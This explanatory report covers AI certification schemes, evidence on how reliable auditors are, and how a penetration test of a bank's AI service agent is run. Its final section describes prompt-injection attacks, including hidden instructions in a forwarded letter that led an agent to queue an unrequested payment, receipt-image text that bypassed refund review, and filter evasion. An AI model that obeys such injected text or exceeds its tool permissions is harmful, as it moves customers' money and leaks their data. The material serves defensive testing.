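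ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, has the same general structure but covers AI management systems. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) describes it as the first international standard of its kind, for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation has to assess how its AI systems affect people, assign responsibility for the systems and manage them from design to retirement. An auditor checks that it does this, but nobody has to test a model. The utility could hold the certificate because it had assessed the risk of a wrong switching order, recorded its decision and followed its procedure, even if its assistant still produced dangerous orders. Sensiba, an accounting firm, also says that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba is right, although it had an interest in saying so because it was announcing that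 it would also offer audits for a rival scheme.

The certified scope can also be narrow. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* calls the standard's concept of an organisation "quite flexible" in answer to a question about certifying a single department. A supplier could truthfully advertise a certificate that covers one team while another team builds the product the bank buys. The bank should ask for the certificate, which states the scope and the version of the statement of applicability, and for the statement itself.

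Until July 2025, certifiers had only general rules to follow when they audited AI management. ISO (2025) then added ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for all certifiers of management systems. According to NABCB, the new requirements are that each auditor has at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training in auditing. During a transition that runs into 2027, someone can qualify to lead an audit with three ISO/IEC 27001 audits instead of three on AI management. A year of AI experience should be enough to question a risk assessment sensibly, but it may well not be enough to judge whether a defence against prompt injection would work, although the team can bring in a technical expert.

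To avoid conflicts of interest, certifiers may not carry out their clients' internal audits or advise them on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Someone who has advised a client normally has to wait two years before auditing it. Each certificate must also state that it does not authorise the client to label its products or services as certified, for example by calling a chatbot "ISO 42001 certified".

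Under these rules, the client still chooses and pays the certifier, which is the most basic conflict of interest. The sellers also have products at several stages. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a sales page from the British Standards Institution (BSI), offers the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate itself. The rules permit this as long as the training is generic and the pre-assessment only settles scope and readiness. But BSI would be reluctant to fail a company that has bought everything else from it.

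### AIUC-1 and its tests of agents

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025 in an attempt to certify the AI agent itself. Security executive Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An accredited auditor collects evidence about the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

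The certificate lasts for twelve months, and the company must repeat the tests at least every three months to keep it. The consultancy page CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* sets out what third parties have to test on that schedule:

- harmful outputs, including offensive content, bias, deception and high-risk advice
- outputs outside the agent's purpose, such as political discussion from a banking agent
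- other high-risk outputs that the company has identified for itself
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact
- tool calls, to see whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its remit

The tests of tool calls matter most to the bank, because they concern what the agent can do to accounts and payments. The requirement on prompt injection is looser. The company must have an adversarial testing programme, but CompliancePoint does not say how often testing must happen and does not mention a third party. None of the listed requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. If the testers only asked the agent openly to exceed its authority, the agent could pass without being tested on an email that contains malicious instructions. The bank should ask whether the latest quarterly test included such an email.

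Zeltser also notes that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit and which tools it has. A buyer needs to find out which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Some of the safety and society controls concern matters of judgement, for which documents alone can be enough evidence.

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated some ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a lenient certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses on certified agents. This is a real incentive that ordinary certifiers don't quite have, but it works only for losses that the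 policies cover and that AIUC bears itself. It does little for a bank customer whose private records leak without an insured loss. In *AIUC $40m*, a report on the company's $40 million fundraising, Neely (2026) suggests that directors ask AI sellers who insures them and what the policy excludes.

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a partnership. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the product as a combined assurance for AI agents. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers a company's general controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems. "Independent" is an overstatement, because the scheme's author also insures the product. The partnership gives the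 AICPA's members a new service to sell and gives AIUC the backing of an established profession.

Other firms also have more than one stake in the scheme. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had an AI agent of its own certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. An AIUC co-founder said this was "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the AIUC-1 controls audit alongside BSI's ISO business. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added the certification to its STAR registry, where the bank might see it next to suppliers' self-assessments.

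In November, BlackLine said it was the first agentic financial operations platform to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks than uncertified ones.

### Personal-data and health-data rules

All of these schemes are voluntary, though a customer may insist on one. Laws on personal data can make testing or auditing compulsory, but their requirements vary a good deal. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing and evaluating the security measures. It doesn't specify how often to test or require an outside tester. The bank decides what is appropriate and has to defend the decision if the regulator asks. Under Article 28, it must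 also have a contractual right to audit any supplier that processes personal data on its behalf. A large model company may offer a SOC 2 report instead of letting the bank's auditors in, which is one reason to read the report closely.

California's regulations, in force since January 2026, are more specific. They require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They also require them of businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million that handle the data of at least 250,000 people or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 people. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue must certify completion of their first audit by 1 April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. The auditor may be an employee, but must be independent of the security programme and may not rely mainly on management's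 assertions. The audit includes access controls, encryption and penetration testing, where applicable. The law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy act, so the audit would exclude much of what the bank's agent reads. It could still cover data about job applicants or visitors to the bank's website.

American hospitals and health insurers follow the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA. The current rule calls for periodic technical and non-technical evaluations of security but sets no fixed interval. A revision proposed in January 2025 would require a penetration test at least once every 12 months, vulnerability scans at least every six months and a yearly audit of compliance with the rule, according to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. The audit could be internal. The proposal would also require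 encryption, multi-factor authentication and network separation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

None of this is law yet, and it may never be. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) counted nearly 5,000 comments by March 2025 and describes widespread opposition to the cost of compliance. In 2026 the health department moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). A hospital that buys an AI system today therefore cannot assume that the seller has had a penetration test, and should require one in the contract. If the bank's agent handles card numbers, the bank must also comply with PCI DSS, the card industry's own standard.

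### What each document supports

The table assumes that the auditor was competent and honest and that the scope includes the AI system in question.

| Document | What a reader can conclude about the AI system | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The organisation manages information-security risks around the system by a method that an outsider has sampled | Whether it considered AI-specific attacks, and whether the model resists them |
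| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation assigns responsibility for the system, assesses its risks and effects, and follows up on problems | Whether the model or agent is secure, since no test of either is required |
| Accreditation of a certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier meets set rules on competence and conflicts of interest | Anything about the client's system |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The accountant's opinion on whether controls around the system were suitably designed on one date | Whether anyone followed them afterwards |
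| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The accountant's opinion on whether those controls also worked over a stated period, with any exceptions found | How excluded suppliers and the customer perform, and usually how the model responds to attack |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor reviewed controls for a named agent, and testers probed its outputs and tool calls | How it behaves with other tools or a newer model, and how hard the testers tried prompt injection |

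## How reliable the auditors are

An audit report is only as reliable as the auditor's work, which readers normally cannot check. Researchers can check it by measuring the same thing again or by giving the auditor a system whose flaws the researchers already know. The best evidence of this kind comes from pollution control and online shopping, so applying it to audits of AI systems requires care.

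### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work.

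Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and factories all told them the audit system produced unreliable information. Factories that still hired their own auditors during the study paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

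The researchers then changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other factories, without warning the auditors there.

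Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just under it. The new rules lowered the rate by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year (15 of 34 in the second year), and the improvement held when researchers compared each firm's work under the old rules with its work under the new ones. Those firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, but reported it more honestly when someone other than the factory hired, paid and checked them. The factories in the new scheme also reduced their emissions, and the dirtiest, which had the most to fear from the regulator, reduced them most.

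All of these factories got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With a higher fee but no repeat visits, for example, an auditor could still take a bribe, and repeat visits alone would do little if a lenient auditor still attracted more customers.

The financial relationship is the same when the bank hires a certifier, so security auditors are probably also tempted to please their clients. Repeat visits would only partly work as a check on them. A second auditor could go back to the bank's 320 access changes, look at the same 25 and see whether the first auditor had really examined them. Re-checking a judgement that the agent resists prompt injection would be much harder. Two competent penetration testers may well find different weaknesses in one agent, whereas two engineers with the same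 instrument should get similar emission readings. The supplier may also have replaced the model between the testers' visits. A re-check would therefore catch an invented test more easily than a half-hearted one.

Gujarat's regulator could also have a factory's electricity cut off. A SOC 2 report usually goes to customers, who can do little more than buy elsewhere. But a large accounting firm has a more valuable reputation to protect than a small pollution auditor. The rate of false reports in security audits could be much lower than the 29% found in Gujarat, or higher, since no one has measured it.

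### Security scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for keeping inspectors honest by randomly changing what they inspect and seeing whether they report the change. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, did something close to this with companies that scan online shops for the card industry. Merchants that take card payments have to pass these scans every quarter. Most small merchants never have an on-site audit, so their security check consists of the scan and a self-assessment.

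The researchers built a working online shop with 35 security flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the card industry's rules required merchants to repair 26 of those. The researchers obtained scans from six services, with list prices from about $250 to $3,000 a year. The industry's council had approved four of the services. After each service's first scan, the researchers repaired only what the service demanded, ordered another scan, and counted the flaws that remained once the shop had its certificate.

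| Service | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop | Of these, flaws the service had found but let pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, best result | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Approved | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Two approved services with shared equipment | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Not approved | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Not approved, worst result | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six services certified a shop that still accepted passwords over an unencrypted connection and had SQL injection flaws in its login pages. Some kinds of flaw are hard to detect from outside, and the services did try, each sending the shop between 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The result in the last column is harder to excuse, and better scanning technology would not have changed it. Every service noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, yet four of the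 six issued a certificate.

The team also ran its own cautious scanner, with 17 tests, on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. It found at least one flaw on 94% of them, and at least one that should have disqualified the site from certification on 86%. The second figure overstates the danger. The most common of these flaws, present on 63% of sites, was failing to check whether code loaded from other websites had changed, which an attacker could exploit only by first tampering with that code. More directly dangerous flaws were less common. 14% of sites did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection, and 5% exposed a database to the internet. The team also assumed that the sites had passed their scans, because banks require it, but did not confirm this for each site.

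The four approved services are a small sample of the 97 on the council's list in April 2019, and the study did not cover on-site auditors. The researchers had to keep the services anonymous because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so merchants could not use the study to find the strictest scanner.

The council passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests, and told the researchers that it keeps changing those tests so that scanning companies cannot tailor their scanners to them. It also said that it warns or removes scanning companies after feedback from their customers. Customer feedback is a weak safeguard against lenient scanning, because a merchant that passes easily has no reason to complain.

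### The Delve allegations

In both studies, researchers measured what the auditors had missed or misreported. The best-known recent dispute about SOC 2 reports is based on leaked documents and has not produced a comparable finding.

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. In March 2026, deepdelver (2026), an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's customers, accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports without doing the audit work.

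The main evidence is a set of draft reports linked from a spreadsheet that anyone could open. The writer counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2, and found one distinctive sentence about security software in 493 of the 494. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the response to security incidents was not tested because there had been no incidents, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. They also all recorded that no customer had left during the period and that key staff had not changed significantly. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system.

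Shared wording by itself proves little, because companies that use the same software often adopt the same controls. The identical results are harder to explain, because it is very unlikely that 259 companies all went through the audit period, which the writer gives as three months, without losing a customer. But these were drafts, and an auditor could replace placeholder results later. The writer compared drafts with final versions, found no difference except a digital signature, and claims that this is true throughout the set. If so, the auditors added nothing to the text, though they might still have run tests. Their working papers would show whether they did, but those are not public.

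Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. Delve says that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, that similar frameworks naturally lead to similar text, and that its ready-made board minutes are templates for customers to correct. In early April the founders called the leak "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Delve then confirmed that it had parted ways with its backer Y Combinator, and co-founder Karun Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth without admitting fraud, according to Infinity Compliance.

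Delve also offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests. A re-audit could be useful, but Delve would introduce the customer to the auditor, so a cautious customer might prefer to find its own.

Both sides agree that Delve supplied draft reports and pre-filled documents, but they disagree about whether the auditors did real work afterwards. No court, regulator or accounting body appears to have ruled publicly on that question.

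The AICPA has meanwhile tightened its supervision of SOC 2 work in general. It relies on peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for these reviewers, and the compliance company CertPro reported that the AICPA planned wider oversight of such reviews from 1 June 2026. By February, before the anonymous post, Journal of Accountancy had already published accountants' warnings that promises of "fast and easy" work threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports, so the tighter supervision should not be read as a verdict on Delve.

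The outcome of the dispute matters to customers because companies that relied on certificates may bear the legal consequences if those certificates turn out to be flawed, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

### Why weak audits survive

A strict auditor can lose clients to a lenient one. *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) reported complaints that some merchants wanted their card-security certificate as cheaply and easily as possible. The security executive Jeremiah Grossman told Vaas, "The entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities." The scanner study suggests that his criticism was fair for at least some services.

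Price can be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. The anonymous writer says that Delve's quote fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and that the lower price covered SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. If that is accurate, the penetration test would have cost at most $30 an hour, even if everything else was free. In this account, the writer's own employer was also at fault. It had no time to rewrite security policies that it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway.

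Many customers apparently fail to read audit reports or to reject weak ones, so lenient audits can still be worth buying. Citing the Delve allegations, Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, warned companies against treating a supplier's SOC 2 report as a formality. Gujarat's regulator barely reviewed its audit reports because it assumed they were wrong, which gave auditors no reason to improve them. Rahaman and colleagues suspect that banks are not much more careful with the quarterly scan reports they receive from merchants.

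SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so even a bank that reads one carefully has no way of knowing that the same sentences appear in hundreds of others.

Qualified people are also scarce. The Pentagon gave a shortage of assessors as one reason for suspending outside checks of ordinary security, and even fewer people can judge an AI agent's defences. An auditor who does not understand the system has to rely on the client's explanations. Scarcity should help good auditors, because they can afford to lose a client, but only if customers can tell them from bad ones. That is hard when a certificate looks much the same whoever did the work.

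### Remedies and objections

Accreditation is the usual remedy. It sets a minimum standard of competence, but Gujarat's auditors were certified, and the four approved scanning services had passed a supervised test. Candidates who know they are being tested will take more care than on an ordinary working day. An accreditor would learn more by testing in secret. It could pose as a customer and submit an AI agent with known flaws, such as a tool with far too much access. This would be practical for penetration testers but expensive for a full audit, because someone would have to invent a company with months of believable records.

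Disclosing financial ties takes little effort. Gekker and colleagues refer to research in which reviewers examined a paper's methods and conclusions more closely after learning of its authors' conflicts of interest. But those reviewers were experts whose job was to find faults, whereas a purchasing department may file the audit report without reading it or the disclosure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods, among other safeguards. People would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, so that nobody audits a recent or prospective employer. The objection is that the people who best understand how AI companies defend their systems have often just left one. A related idea is to make clients change audit firms regularly. Gujarat had such a rule for factories, but it didn't help much, presumably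 because each auditor's next client also wanted leniency. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the Act did not include it.

Experimental evidence from Gujarat supports changing who pays the auditor, at least as part of the package of reforms tested there. A financial regulator could collect a fee from banks and assign auditors from a qualified list. Audits would probably cost more. The central fund in Gujarat paid nearly double the usual price, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously taken no samples would have spent the whole increase on the extra work. Clients would also object, with some reason, to an auditor who did not understand their technology or who worked for a competitor. Choosing auditors at random from a short list of specialists would reduce both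 problems but not remove them.

Insurers could pay instead, though they would care about accuracy only where it affects the losses they cover. On a smaller scale, and without any new law, the bank could join others that rent the same model to hire one auditor and agree on the scope. The supplier would have to consent, but it would find a group of large customers harder to refuse.

An overseer could inspect the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done this for auditors of listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It decides who may do this work, investigates failures and imposes fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for audits of leading AI companies, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body can also publish how often auditors fail. According to Journal of Accountancy, the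 board's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases of an audit firm lacking enough evidence for its opinion than its 2024 inspections did. A falling rate can mean better audits or more lenient inspections, so the overseer's work also needs to be checked. An overseer for AI audits would also compete with audit firms for the same scarce specialists.

Unannounced re-checks of a random sample of audits look like the best first step. They cost a fraction as much as the audits and would give accreditors and overseers evidence about auditors' ordinary work. Duflo and colleagues would probably add that an auditor who fails a re-check has to face a penalty.

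### Audits of the companies that supply the models

The bank rents its model, so it depends on what outsiders can learn about the supplier. Most outside assessments of AI developers use only public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer allows deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and has considerable influence over the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results.

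Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of "frontier" developers, meaning those whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at the whole company, because a customer's data can leak through an internal system or a careless employee even if the model behaves perfectly. They would examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including AIUC, and could gain work from the proposal.

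The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how much the auditor may see and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Suppose the bank's supplier claims to delete customers' emails after 30 days. The checks described here are illustrations.

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and reaches conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor might look at the deletion setting and accept the company's word that no other copies exist.
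- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. This could mean interviewing engineers and reading internal records to find out whether another team keeps copies.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes. Instead of accepting a list of databases, the auditor might search for them independently.
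- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out significant deception. Even a company determined to hide a second copy of the emails could not do so.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. So even a very good audit of the bank's supplier today depends a good deal on the supplier's honesty. A high level does not guarantee good security, since an AAL-2 audit could conclude that the company protects its data badly.

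The proposal handles outdated audit results better than a yearly certificate does. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, for instance after the release of a new model. However, deeper access adds a security risk, because an auditor who holds a developer's secrets becomes another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders might receive only a summary, and the bank would then have to trust conclusions without seeing all the reasons for them.

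On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The agreement carries out part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors a month before the standards they will be audited against are due. The hiring deadline alone also doesn't settle who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, who reads the results or what happens to a company that hires nobody. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for an audit at AAL-1 or below.

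*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits suit systems that change quickly better than a single audit would. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as is usual, the auditors will have a financial incentive to get their contracts renewed each year by a handful of very large clients.

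## How a penetration test of an AI system is carried out

Suppose the bank wants to open its service agent to all customers and hires an outside firm to attack it first. The example and its numbers are invented, but the procedure largely follows OWASP's *AI security testing*, a free guide that covers the process from setting the scope to retesting after repairs. The guide leaves ordinary penetration testing to other publications but recommends combining it with AI tests when the target is an agent. The bank buys both together because a thief would use whichever flaw was easiest to exploit.

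### Contract, consent and scope

Attacking someone else's computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, for example under Britain's Computer Misuse Act or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the testers need written authorisation from someone at the bank who is entitled to give it. The document names the systems, test accounts, dates and permitted methods.

The bank can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier's terms may well forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, as many of the tests do. The bank therefore asks the supplier for written consent and a separate test account. Without them, the supplier might mistake the testers for criminals and suspend the bank's account, which would stop the live agent. If the supplier refuses, the testers can still attack the bank's tools, data and website, but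 the report has to state that they did not attack the model. The bank also needs to check the testing rules of the cloud company that hosts the rest of the system.

The scope covers the agent, its prompts, the account look-up service, the payment tool, the clerks' payment queue and the retrieval store, which is a searchable collection of help articles and past case notes. It excludes the supplier's internal systems.

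Under the rules of engagement, the testers may move money only between test accounts, must stay below an agreed number of messages per hour, and must report a flaw the same day they find it if criminals could already be using it. Each side names a person who can stop the test at any time. The bank must also decide whether the testers may try to mislead its clerks. OWASP recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or a long run of requests leads people to approve things they would normally reject. The bank decides not to allow it this time, so the test will not show how well the clerks' check works.

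To protect customers, the testers work on a duplicate of the system with fictitious accounts. The duplicate needs the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as the live system. Leaving out the live mail filter would make the agent look less secure than it is, while giving it fewer tools would make it look more secure. The testers briefly check the live settings to confirm that the duplicate matches. If they see a real customer's record during that check, they stop, note where it appeared and tell the bank without copying it. The contract also specifies where the testers may store evidence, when they must delete it and whether they may enter it into their own AI tools.

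### Threat model, access and reconnaissance

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and where they could get in. OWASP advises testers to list every agent, tool, data source and external input, including retrieved documents and tool outputs. For the bank, the likely attackers include a stranger who writes to the agent's mailbox, a customer who wants to see other people's accounts, a company whose letter a customer forwards, and an employee who can edit help articles.

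The bank then decides how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test, they would start with only an email address and perhaps one customer account. This would be realistic but wasteful, because they would spend much of their paid time discovering things the bank could have told them on the first day. A patient attacker could spend months on the same work. The bank can't offer a full white-box test because it rents the model, so it chooses a grey-box test and gives the testers its prompts, tool descriptions, permission settings and logs.

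Keeping a model's internals secret provides only limited protection. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers cannot see inside it, and their first attempts to mislead it fail. They then train their own model on a database of horse pictures and use it to find misleading images, some of which also fool the original. An attacker with a few days and the right skills could build a similar copy of the small model that the bank's mail filter uses to spot prompt injection, and use it to prepare an attack. The testers of the bank's system therefore include this method.

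The testers then do reconnaissance, mapping the system as it really is. The testing firm TrustedSec works mostly by hand. According to its *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, its testers identify the inputs the model relies on, then study how the model interacts with other software and where the business process might expose something. The bank's testers compare their map with the bank's inventory, and any tool the agent can call that is missing from the inventory is already a finding.

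Before attacking, testers send ordinary requests to confirm that each control works in normal use. Otherwise they could not tell whether a control failed because of the attack or had never worked.

### What the testers attack

| Part of the system | What the testers try to find out | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Whether text in emails, attachments or tool results can steer the agent | The agent discloses data or attempts an action because of that text |
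| Separation between customers | Whether one customer can reach another's records, including through the agent's memory | The agent or a tool fetches the other customer's data, even if the reply omits it |
| Tool permissions | Whether the look-up and payment tools enforce their own limits | A tool accepts a request beyond the customer's rights or the agent's task |
| Retrieval store | Who can add, change and retrieve documents | A search returns a document to someone who may not read it, or an outsider's document changes what the agent does |
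| Output handling | What browsers and other programs do with the agent's text | A program runs code or opens a link that an attacker slipped into an answer |
| Secrets | Whether passwords, access keys or hidden instructions appear in answers, logs or settings | An unauthorised person can read a working key, or hidden instructions that help with a further attack |
| Logging | Whether staff would notice an attack and could reconstruct it | The logs omit an action, the agent can alter them, or no alert reaches anyone |
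| Suppliers | Which outside models and components the agent uses, and how the bank checks updates | The bank would install a tampered component, or a supplier has more access than it needs |
| Ordinary web and cloud flaws | Whether login pages, servers and file storage have conventional weaknesses | A tester gets in or reads data without involving the model |

The most useful test of the tools bypasses the model. Testers send requests directly to the software that controls access, as an attacker who had taken over the agent could. If that software refuses an improper payment, the safety of customers' money does not depend on the model's judgement. OWASP does not consider a rule enforced against prompt injection if it exists only in the system prompt.

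The retrieval store also needs its own tests. The testers add a harmless, recognisable document by a route an attacker could use, such as an edited help article. They check that it appears in search results before testing whether the agent follows instructions in such a document, because otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the agent never saw the text. They also search the store directly with different users' credentials, and delete a document to see whether it disappears from the search index and from temporary copies. Many failures here come from faulty settings, which testers who only converse with the agent would miss.

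Some published examples come from Kroll, a consultancy that sells these tests and so benefits if companies worry about such flaws. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025. It says testers "frequently" found prompt injection but gives no rate, and it does not name the clients. The cases illustrate the flaws but can't show how common they are.

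The case most relevant to the bank involves a retailer that let customers claim a refund by uploading a photograph of a receipt. Its AI system paid straightforward claims and sent doubtful ones to staff. Kroll's testers placed text over the image of an invoice and got the system to approve a refund immediately, without the manual review. The bank's testers should therefore check whether any payment can bypass the clerks' queue, as well as whether the agent puts false payments into it.

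Another client had an app that produced personalised health insurance brochures. The testers got it to generate one containing malicious code, which might have let an attacker steal health data. The app's developers could have prevented this by treating the model's output as untrusted. At an online pharmacy, the testers got past a filter meant to block prompt injection and made the system give inaccurate information about drugs.

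When an attack works, the testers do only what is needed to prove its impact. A €1 payment in the queue is enough to show that the agent will prepare a false payment, so the testers need not release it. They also remove any documents they added to the store.

### Repeated runs

Testing for a missing access check in ordinary software usually gives the same result every time. A language model's answers vary, partly because the software running it normally picks each word with some randomness, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the fifth attempt. OWASP therefore tells testers to repeat each attack and report how often it worked, instead of a single pass or fail. Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

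To count successes reliably, testers pair each attack with an automatic check for the harm itself. In an example from OWASP, a support ticket contains hidden text meant to make an agent reveal a password. The attack counts as a success if the agent calls the password tool and then takes any action that sends data outside. Searching only the agent's replies for passwords would miss a leak through another tool.

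Long conversations need separate tests, because an attack that fails in the first message may succeed by the tenth. Testers also vary the wording and format of attacks that a filter has caught. If a variation eventually works, OWASP gives the filter little credit for the delay, because attackers also have software that generates variations.

The testers also run harmless requests to check that the defenses don't block legitimate work. The bank could stop many attacks by blocking every email that mentions a payment, but that would make the agent useless.

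### A sample finding

In this finding, a customer forwards the bank a letter from a company and asks what it means. The testers wrote the letter and hid instructions in it.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Finding | A forwarded letter can make the agent prepare a payment that the customer did not request |
| Conditions | Duplicate system, 9–11 March; same model version, prompts, permissions and mail filter as the live agent; fictitious customer; grey-box access |
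| Attacker | Anyone who can persuade a customer to forward a document. The testers had read the tool descriptions, which an outsider would have to guess or extract |
| Repetitions | Three versions of the letter, each in 20 new sessions. The agent prepared a payment in 14 of 60 sessions (9, 4 and 1 for the three versions). It prepared none in 20 sessions with the same letter but no hidden instructions |
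| Impact | A €1 payment to the testers' account entered the clerks' queue, labelled as the customer's request. The tool would have accepted up to €2,000. The testers did not release any payment |
| Detection | The log recorded the payment but not the letter that led to it. Nobody received an alert |
| Severity | High. The attacker needs no account at the bank, and a released payment may be hard to recover. It is not critical, because a clerk must still release the payment |
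| Cause | The payment tool accepts any request made during a customer's session. The rule that the customer must have asked for the payment exists only in the system prompt |
| Repair | The payment service asks the customer to confirm the payee and amount in the bank's app, and refuses anything unconfirmed. Until this works, disable payments in sessions with forwarded documents |
| Not tested | Whether clerks would notice the false payment; letters in other languages |

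The 20 sessions without hidden instructions matter because agents also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. If the agent had prepared unwanted payments in five of those sessions, it would have had a fault unrelated to the attack, and the testers could not have attributed all 14 payments to the attack.

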